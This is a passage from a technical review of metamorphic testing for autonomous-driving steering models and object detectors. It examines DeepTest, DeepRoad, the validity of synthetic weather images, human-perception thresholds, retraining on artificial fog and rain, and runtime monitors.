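Tian and colleagues concede that rotating an image by 30 degrees can alter the correct steering angle. Suppose a straight lane runs from the bottom center of a 640 × 480 frame to the horizon at the center. Rotating the frame by an angle *q* about its center moves the near end of the lane sideways by 240 sin *q* pixels, which is 13 pixels at 3 degrees and 120 pixels at 30 degrees, while the far end stays in place. Apart from the tilted horizon, the lane then looks as it would from a car that had drifted out of it, whose driver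 should steer back.

A sideways translation is ambiguous in a similar way. If the camera has turned slightly in its mount, the car still points along the road and the correct steering angle hasn't changed. If the car has turned, the picture shifts in almost the same way, but the driver has to steer back. With a camera that covers 60 degrees horizontally, a shift of 50 pixels corresponds to a turn of about 5 degrees. A car pointing 5 degrees off course at 20 m/s would reach the lane line in about half a second.

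NVIDIA's engineers treated such images as evidence that the car was off course, and trained DAVE-2 on shifted and rotated images with steering labels corrected to bring the car back to its lane. A model that learned this correction would violate an invariance relation. A directional relation would suit translation better. If the road shifts right in the image, the model should steer further right or keep the same angle.

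Changing the weather doesn't move the road, so the correct steering angle is less likely to change, except perhaps on a slippery surface. But a generated image can also change the scene by accident. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens with image classifiers. They ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. Each generator started from a known label, such as the digit 5 or pizza, and produced images that the classifier got wrong. Two people then chose what each image showed, or answered that it didn't belong to the collection. The study had 220 participants and left out images on which the two people disagreed.

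The table shows the product of two of the study's percentages, the share of images that people could recognize and the share of those that still showed the original digit or object. This product is roughly the share of reported mistakes that were real.

| Generator | How it makes an image | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Adds patches or changes the brightness | 75% | 61% | 85% |
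| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise to the pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Changes the latent vector of a generative model | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes the early layers of a generative model | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the outline of the digit | 93% | 5% | Not tested |

A convincing image can still be a bad test. Of the house-number images that Sinvad generated, people recognized 90% as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The generator counted any answer other than 5 as a mistake, even in one case where people saw a 1 and a classifier that answered "1" would have been right.

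These rates probably overstate the problem for DeepRoad. The five generators search until the classifier's output changes, which favors images whose content has changed. DeepRoad converts each frame once, without using the steering angle. The samples are also small, with 100 images per generator for digits and house numbers and 20 for photographs.

### Whether the image could occur on a road

Besides the fog in DeepTest's images, Zhang and colleagues object to the empty bands that translation leaves at the edges. They also object to the rain, which leaves the picture sharp, although real rain usually wets the camera or windshield and blurs the view.

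DeepRoad's images look more natural than DeepTest's, but its GAN can erase a tree or a car, which DeepTest's filters cannot do. A missing car is harder to notice than a black band because the picture still looks like an ordinary snowy road. A natural-looking image may therefore still be an unfair test.

An unrealistic image can still be a fair test. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity, which requires only that a person can confidently recognize what the image shows. Many of DeepTest's foggy images are probably valid, since a person could still follow the road in them. A model that fails on these images has a real weakness, but its failure rate on them is a poor estimate of how often it would fail in real fog.

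A program can remove some of the bad images. Riccio and Tonella tested two such programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains an autoencoder on the classifier's own training images and rejects any new image that the autoencoder rebuilds poorly. On average, the programs accepted 84% of the generated images, and they agreed with people 78% of the time.

The two programs wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. Each rejected at least 99 of DeepJanus's 100 house numbers, which were black and white, although people recognized 61% of the ones they agreed on with each other. Both programs also accepted every generated photograph, including some of Sinvad's that people found meaningless. The programs measure only how closely an image resembles the training data. If all the training photographs were taken in sunshine, the programs might well reject a real photograph of a snowy road.

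### Whether the model was meant for such conditions

The Udacity recordings seem to have been entirely sunny, so there is little reason to expect models trained on them to steer well in snow. Zhang and colleagues cite the theory that explains why. Suppose the training images come from some distribution *D*, and *E* is the model's error rate on new images from *D*. Successful training means that *E* is probably small:

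$$\Pr(E \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \sigma,$$

where ε and σ are small numbers. This condition covers only images from *D*. If *D* contains no snow, a model can satisfy it perfectly and still steer at random on a snowy road.

Ordinary programs often reject input they weren't written for. A square-root routine that works only on positive numbers should report an error if it receives −4. A steering model, however, accepts any image of the right size and returns an angle, so the driver gets no warning that the model has never been trained on snow.

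DeepRoad is inconsistent about whether a violation in snow is the model's fault. It counts a large change in steering angle in snow as a possible fault of the model, but its check on incoming images treats snow as invalid input. With a cutoff that Zhang and colleagues suggest, this check would reject all of their real rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. If the generated weather resembles the real footage as closely as they claim, the check would also have rejected most of DeepRoad's test images before they reached the steering model.

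A car on a public road may meet snow even if its training data contained none. Whether the steering model had a fault or was used in the wrong conditions matters little to the people inside, but it matters to the developer, who can collect snowy images, add a check that hands control back to the driver, or restrict the car to dry weather. A driving system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it should work. A steering failure in snow is a fault in a car sold for use all year, but hardly in a contest entry judged on a few minutes of sunny video. For the Udacity models, violations in heavy snow are therefore better evidence of a gap in the training data than of a mistake in the model. Violations in slightly brighter light are stronger evidence of a mistake, because such light can occur on any sunny day.

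### Changes that people can see through

Hu, Salay and colleagues in Toronto and Waterloo have proposed using human vision to decide what a model should be able to handle. If an image change doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect the model's either. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* demonstrates the idea on YOLOv4, an object detector. After faint random noise was added to a street photograph, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light. It also found a car it had missed in the original. The requirement counts both changes in the detector's output as violations, although the second is an improvement.

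That demonstration used a formula rather than human judgment to decide which noise was invisible. The formula allowed a variance of up to 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in much image software, this would typically shift a pixel by about 66 of 255 gray levels, which anybody would notice. The noise that caused YOLOv4's error had a variance of 0.001, or about 8 gray levels, so the example is still valid.

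Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the formula's verdict with an experiment on about 2,000 people. They still needed a common scale for different kinds of image change, because 10 units of brightness and 10 units of blur aren't comparable. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. The amount of visual change is then

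$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then decided whether the image contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The researchers then sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse on the altered images than on the originals.

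They set two thresholds for each change. Up to the accuracy threshold, people were as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Up to the consistency threshold, people's answers for the altered and original images matched about as often as when the change was tiny.

| Image change | Accuracy threshold | Consistency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
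| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random color changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of these thresholds are surprisingly high. People could still recognize cars when blur had removed nearly all the visual information that VIF measures.

A model has to match this performance within the same range of changes. Its accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals, and its answers must be as consistent as they are under tiny alterations. The consistency requirement needs no labels, so it is a metamorphic relation in which the size of the image change is limited to what people tolerate. Testers who choose the settings by hand can set them too high or too low. In ImageNet-C, a standard collection of altered photographs, the brightness changes exceed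 what people tolerated, while the noise, blur and frost stay below it.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the failures were less serious than that suggests. When the brightness changed, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.56% to 99.17%. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry photographs, where one model fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. The statistical test is also so strict about evidence that a model is no worse than required that a model exactly matching the required performance would fail about 95% of the time.

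Applying this method to driving would take new experiments. The thresholds depend on the images, and the one for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The participants only had to recognize a car, while a steering test would need people to judge where the road goes. They also saw the images for only 0.2 seconds, much less time than a driver has to see the road, and people with more time might tolerate larger changes. VIF isn't designed for rotation or translation, so the method doesn't settle the problem of the 30-degree rotation.

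Even so, a human limit is a much better basis for a weather test than a setting chosen by the tester. If people can still follow the road in a foggy image and the model can't, its developer has little excuse. The method sets no requirement for thicker fog, although a car should at least slow down in it.

### Whether the steering was unsafe

A fixed tolerance in degrees can't separate safe from unsafe steering on every road. An error on a single frame need not cause a crash, so errors that last longer are more informative. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) examined whether steering errors in offline tests are associated with a car leaving its lane. They repeated a 2020 study by Ul Haq and colleagues in which Autumn and Chauffeur drove in a simulator. In the 2020 study, many cars strayed about 1.5 meters or more from the lane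 center even though their steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees over the whole drive. Ul Haq and colleagues attributed this to small errors accumulating when the model controls the car.

Stocco and colleagues suspected that averaging over a whole drive had hidden the errors that mattered, because a car may steer well for a minute and badly for the last few seconds. They measured the error only over the three seconds (63 frames) before the car left the road. They trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-meter track, and to drive in a simulated copy of the track. To make the models fail, they added fog, blur, noise and similar effects to the camera images.

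This time the offline errors agreed well with the failures on the track, with few false alarms and few misses. That supports using an average over several seconds as a warning sign, but it doesn't validate the single-frame violations that DeepTest and DeepRoad count.

The design also can't measure how often a model exceeds the tolerance in fog but still keeps the car in its lane, which is the rate that would be most useful to a tester. Every drive with altered images in the analysis ended with the car off the road, so the few false alarms all came from successful drives with unaltered images.

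### DeepTest's manual check

Tian and colleagues looked through the 6,339 errors DeepTest reported and judged 130, or 2%, to be false positives. Ninety of the 130 came from the Rambo model. The table shows false positives as a share of the errors reported in each group.

| Model | Simple changes | Guided search | Rain | Fog | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 5 of 152 (3%) | 3 of 89 (3%) | 12 of 650 (2%) | 6 of 201 (3%) | 26 of 1,092 (2%) |
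| Epoch | 14 of 129 (11%) | 0 of 65 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 135 | 14 of 393 (4%) |
| Rambo | 8 of 49 (16%) | 43 of 666 (6%) | 11 of 27 (41%) | 28 of 4,112 (0.7%) | 90 of 4,854 (2%) |
| Total | 27 of 330 (8%) | 46 of 820 (6%) | 23 of 741 (3%) | 34 of 4,448 (0.8%) | 130 of 6,339 (2%) |

The overall false positive rate of 2% depends heavily on Rambo's errors in fog. Without the fog images, the rate for the three models together is 5%. The rate is highest for the simple changes, even though only those went through the transformation filter. One false positive that Tian and colleagues print is an image shifted by 50 pixels in each direction, for which the driver's original steering angle may no longer be correct.

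The check is useful evidence that most of the reported errors aren't just the result of a very tight tolerance, because the people who looked at the images thought the steering was wrong for the scene. But a person can judge a steering angle in an artificial fog image without asking whether such fog exists or whether anyone designed the model for it, so the check doesn't address those two assumptions. It also covers only reported errors, so it misses cases where the model is consistently wrong, such as steering toward the curb in both sun and fog.

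Tian and colleagues call their inspection "subjective and approximate." They had built the tool, knew it had flagged every image they were inspecting, and don't report how often they disagreed before settling on a verdict. The outside drivers who rated AutoMT's and RMT's violations were less convinced that the violations were faults of the model, but those studies used other models and mostly different relations, so their rates don't apply to DeepTest. A fairer check of DeepTest would give outside drivers a mix of violations and passes without telling them which was which.

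## Using violations to retrain and to monitor

Developers usually correct a steering model by retraining it with altered images added to the training data, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. Each altered image needs a label, and the easiest choice is the driver's steering angle for the seed image. If the alteration makes that label wrong, as a large rotation can, retraining teaches the model to steer badly, which is worse than the false positive the label would produce in a test.

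### DeepTest's retraining experiment

Tian and colleagues retrained one of their three models, Epoch, as follows.

1. They took the images from a single Udacity recording, HMB_3.bag, and made foggy and rainy copies with DeepTest's filters.
2. They drew 66% of these copies at random and added them to Epoch's original training data.
3. They retrained Epoch on the combined set.
4. They tested the old and the new Epoch on the remaining 34% of the copies, and on the unaltered versions of those images.

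| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| With fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| With rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

DeepTest claims an accuracy gain of up to 46%, which is the drop in average error on artificial rain in the last row of the table. If these errors are mislabeled RMSEs, like DeepTest's other figures, the error in fog fell from about 4.5 degrees to 2.5. Because the errors are rounded to two decimals, the drop on unaltered images could be anywhere from almost nothing to 19%.

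The experiment shows that Epoch can learn to steer through DeepTest's fog and rain without losing accuracy on clear roads, which was not guaranteed. It is much weaker evidence that the retrained Epoch would handle real weather, because the same filters produced the training and test images.

The random split makes the test even easier. If Tian and colleagues assigned each copy to the training or test set independently, there was an 88% chance that the training set contained a foggy copy of at least one of the two frames next to a given foggy test frame. Adjacent frames show practically the same road and have practically the same label. Training on the first two thirds of the drive and testing on the last third would have avoided most of this overlap, and testing on a second drive would have been better.

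The experiment also did not control for the extra training. The retrained Epoch was trained on more images than the old one, and the extra images all came from the road on which it was then tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training on that road rather than from exposure to fog and rain. Retraining another copy of Epoch on the same frames without fog or rain would have separated the two effects. The retrained model's error in rain (0.07) is lower than its error on the clear versions (0.09), which is odd if rain makes the road harder to see, but would make sense if the model had partly memorized the rainy copies.

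Epoch was also a convenient choice for retraining. Rambo, with its 4,112 errors in fog, had far more room to improve, but Tian and colleagues don't report retraining it. They also don't report how many violations the retrained Epoch still produced. The training images were a random sample of all the copies, whether or not the old model had failed on them, so the experiment doesn't test whether violations are especially useful for training.

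Zhang and colleagues report no retraining with DeepRoad. They suggest that developers use its violations as a guide to what real footage to collect.

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* describes a similar experiment on two other steering models, AutoPilot and one from Comma AI. The researchers trained a fog generator to make a clear image look foggy and to push the steering model's output at least 0.5 radians (about 30 degrees) from its output on the clear image. They then trained the steering models on foggy copies of the training images and tested them on foggy copies of the test images.

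| Steering model | Average deviation caused by fog, trained on clear images | Trained on foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPilot | 1.81 radians (104°) | 0.17 radians (10°) |
| Comma AI | 1.88 radians (108°) | 0.20 radians (11°) |

These are steering-wheel angles, and the drop is very large. But the generator was trained to fool the old models, so a fair test would train another one against the new models. An attacker or a different kind of fog could still expose weaknesses that retraining didn't remove. The remaining deviations also vary a lot. For AutoPilot, the reported spread is 0.4 radians around an average of 0.17, so the model probably still turns the wheel a long way on some foggy images.

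### Whether violations make better training data

In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models* (2023), Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues at Kyushu University tested whether the violations themselves matter. They built on MetaOD's method of pasting an extra object into a photograph. They ran a version of the YOLO detector on COCO's everyday scenes and worked with 183,361 objects that it detected reliably.

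For each of these objects, they pasted other objects nearby, 100 times at each of five distances. They measured distance from the part of the picture that most influenced the detection, which they located with a Grad-CAM heatmap. A test failed if the detector lost the original object, changed its class or moved its box too far. The average failure rate was 14.2%.

They then retrained the detector separately on two training sets, one with objects pasted where the detector had failed and one with objects pasted at random positions.

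| Objects pasted into each training image | Failure rate, pasted at random positions | Failure rate, pasted at failure positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 11.4% |

Failure positions gave the lower rate in every row. Retraining with four or five objects at random positions left the detector worse than before. DeepTest lacks this comparison, which supports retraining on violations rather than on altered images in general. Wang and Su's much smaller retraining trial with MetaOD suggested the same.

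Even the best setting, with three objects, repaired the detector unevenly. About 33% of the objects had almost no failures afterwards and another 41% had fewer than before, but 26% had more. Wang and colleagues call these new failures overfitting and consider some unavoidable, but they reduced them somewhat in a trial on animals. For images whose failure positions lay close together, they pasted objects into that cluster instead of at scattered failure positions, which cut new failures from 2.66 to 1.84 per 100 tests.

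The drop from 14.2% to 10.3% probably overstates the benefit of retraining. The researchers made the new training images from the photographs on which the detector had failed, and they seem to have reused those photographs in the second round of tests, since they track whether each object's failures went up or down. They also don't report the retrained detector's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The improvement may not carry over to driving, because a COCO picture with a phone pasted beside a man is quite different from a wet road at night.

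### From artificial weather to real weather

TigAug's retrained traffic-light detectors had the same limitation as DeepTest's Epoch. They improved greatly on images with TigAug's artificial weather but hardly at all on ordinary images. Developers need models trained on artificial weather to be tested on real weather. Several studies have done this for object detection and for segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. None of them retrained a steering model.

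*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) is especially useful because it tests models on both artificial and real rain. The paper adds rain to 1,000 clear images from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, in three ways: physics-based rendering, which simulates falling drops and draws their streaks; a CycleGAN trained on real rainy frames; and a combination of the two. It then trains existing models a little further on each set and tests them on real nuScenes images.

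| Further training | Detection, clear | Detection, real rain | Segmentation, clear | Segmentation, real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 16.3 | 40.8 | 18.7 |
| Rendered rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 25.6 |
| GAN rain | 32.3 | 18.1 | – | – |
| Both combined | 30.6 | 19.7 | – | – |

Training on artificial rain did improve performance in real rain. The paper reports a 21% detection gain from the combined method, which is correct as a ratio, but the detector had lost about 16 points between clear and rainy images and recovered only 3.4 of them. The paper calls the improvements "quite modest." The segmentation gain looks larger but is based on 25 rainy images.

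The same approach looked far better on artificial rain. In the heaviest simulated downpour, the original detector's score fell from 34.6 to 20.4, while the detector trained on rendered rain scored 31.0. Retraining therefore recovered about three quarters of the loss, compared with about a fifth in real rain. The two fractions aren't strictly comparable, because the real rainy images show different streets from the clear ones, and some of those streets may be harder. Still, a developer who saw only the simulated result would overestimate how much retraining helps in real rain.

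Part of the trouble may be that rain produces reflections and puddles as well as streaks. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) draw all three, using a second network's estimate of how far away each part of the scene is. They replaced 9% of the training images for two segmentation models with these pictures and tested the models on real rain from ACDC, a collection of driving images in bad weather.

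The result depends on how one averages the scores. The SegFormer model's score hardly changed when every object class counted equally (0.426 to 0.427), but rose from 0.782 to 0.806 when classes were weighted by the pixels they cover. The GCNet model's pixel-weighted score rose from 0.724 to 0.796. With a larger share of artificial rain (30%), the largest and most consistent gains were on road and sidewalk. That is encouraging for steering, which depends mainly on where the road goes, though nobody tested these models on steering.

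Training on an older set of images with artificial rain, which had streaks and fog but no puddles or reflections, made SegFormer worse in real rain by both averages. Unrealistic weather in the training data can therefore do harm that a test on the same artificial weather wouldn't reveal. For object detection, Tijink and colleagues found no consistent benefit even from their own artificial rain. They point out that their detector looks for objects such as cars and people, while the segmentation gains were in labelling the ground.

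Other results are more favorable. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) made 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy scenes and report better segmentation in real fog around Zurich than earlier methods. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a segmentation model trained on clear ACDC images and artificial fog, rain, snow and night, with no real bad-weather images. It scored 78.6% on ACDC's real bad-weather test images, a result the paper describes as competitive with the best methods. The clear training images came from the same collection as the test images, which probably helped.

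Gains from retraining on artificial weather seem to transfer to real weather only partially and unreliably, though better synthetic images help. DeepTest's fog and rain are crude, so the 44% and 46% improvements it reports are probably well above what Epoch would have gained in real rain or fog on El Camino.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Retraining takes time and leaves some weaknesses, so a car already on the road can use a monitor, a program that warns the driver when the steering model may be unreliable. DeepRoad tested a monitor that checks incoming images.

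1. It shrinks the image to 120 by 90 pixels and runs it through VGGNet, a network that other researchers had trained to recognize objects in photographs.
2. It takes the outputs of one layer as a description of the content. From another layer it computes how strongly each pair of neurons responds in the same places, which describes texture and ignores position.
3. It compresses this description, roughly 430,000 numbers for a standard VGGNet, to three. The method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.
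4. It measures the distance from the result to 600 randomly chosen training images that have gone through the same steps, and averages the 100 smallest distances.
5. It rejects the image if the average is at or above a cutoff.

With $d_k(i)$ as the distance from image *i* to its *k*-th nearest training image and *c* as the cutoff, the check accepts the image if

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} d_k(i) < c.$$

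The average guards against outliers in the training set. If only the nearest training image counted, one unusual frame could allow a whole class of unusual inputs through.

Zhang and colleagues tried the check on 600 real images of each kind of weather. With a cutoff of 2.5, it rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Most sunny images had distances between 0 and 3, and nearly all the rainy and snowy ones had distances above 2, so no cutoff separates the two groups perfectly. When the researchers skipped VGGNet and compared raw pixels, the distances no longer separated the rainy and snowy images from the training data at all.

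At 20 frames per second, a monitor that rejects 21% of sunny images would reject about four frames a second on an ordinary sunny day, and a driver would soon switch it off. Requiring several seconds of rejected frames before a warning might help, though an unfamiliar stretch of sunny road would presumably also produce consecutive rejections.

The 100% and 85% figures are also hard to attribute to the weather. The sunny images came from Udacity's recordings, like the training data, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube, with different cameras on different roads. The check may have been detecting the change of camera. Sunny frames from YouTube would have been a simple control. DeepRoad's generated snow would have been another, since it puts snowy weather on Udacity's roads, but Zhang and colleagues left out artificial images to keep the inputs authentic.

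The check would also need changes to run in a car. PCA computes its three directions from the training images and the new images together, 600 of each, and collecting 600 frames takes 30 seconds. Computing the directions once, from the training images alone, would remove the delay, but the separation might be less clean.

A deeper limitation is that the check doesn't use the steering model. It would accept and reject the same images for Autumn and Rwightman, although Autumn broke DeepRoad's relation in snow about 35 times as often as Rwightman did at the 10-degree bound. Unfamiliar images are a reason for caution, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the rejected images were the ones a model steered badly on.

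### Checking relations while the car drives

MarMot, another monitor, applies metamorphic relations to the camera images during the drive and treats disagreement between the model's outputs as a warning. This suits a moving car well because metamorphic relations don't need labels, which aren't available during the drive.

A monitor can use the mirror relation, which requires the steering angles for a frame and its mirror image to be equal and opposite. Suppose the model returns 4 degrees to the right for the current frame and 3 degrees to the left for its mirror image. These are within a degree of satisfying the relation, so the monitor gives no warning. Later, in fog, the model returns 4 degrees to the right for the frame and 6 degrees to the right for the mirror image. If the relation holds, at least one of those angles must be wrong by 5 degrees or more. The monitor can't identify which,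 but the violation is reason enough to warn the driver.

A violation in offline testing is a possible fault for the developer to investigate, while on the road it is a sign that the model is unreliable at that moment. The monitor is useful if such signs tend to come before bad driving, even when the output for the real frame is fine.

Each relation requires at least one more run of the model per frame, and at 20 frames per second, all processing for a frame must fit within 50 milliseconds. Mirroring or brightening an image takes almost no time, but Baresi and colleagues found that redrawing it with a diffusion model takes a second or two, which is far too slow.

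False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In the digital-twin study, the snow relation predicted 72% of the crashes with a false-alarm rate of 15%, but crashes were very common in that data. If one in 10,000 stretches of ordinary driving led to a crash and the two rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 2,100 false alarms for every correct one. A usable monitor needs either a false-alarm rate hundreds of times lower or a response mild enough that false alarms hardly matter, such as easing off the accelerator.

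The Kyushu study gives a reason to doubt that a simpler monitor, which measures only the model's uncertainty, would be enough. Among objects that the detector had located about equally well, pasting something nearby caused more failures for those it was most certain about. Wang and colleagues conclude that high confidence alone does not make a detection reliable. A monitor based on relations could catch some of these cases, but like an offline metamorphic test it would miss a model that is wrong in a consistent way.

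Retraining can make that blind spot larger. The retrained AutoPilot model hardly reacts to generated fog, so a monitor that adds the same kind of fog and looks for disagreement would rarely raise an alarm, whether or not the model can steer in real fog. DeepRoad's check has a similar problem, since adding artificial snow to the training data makes snowy images look familiar even if the model has learned little from them. A developer who wants to both retrain and monitor should keep some relations out of training and use those for the monitor.
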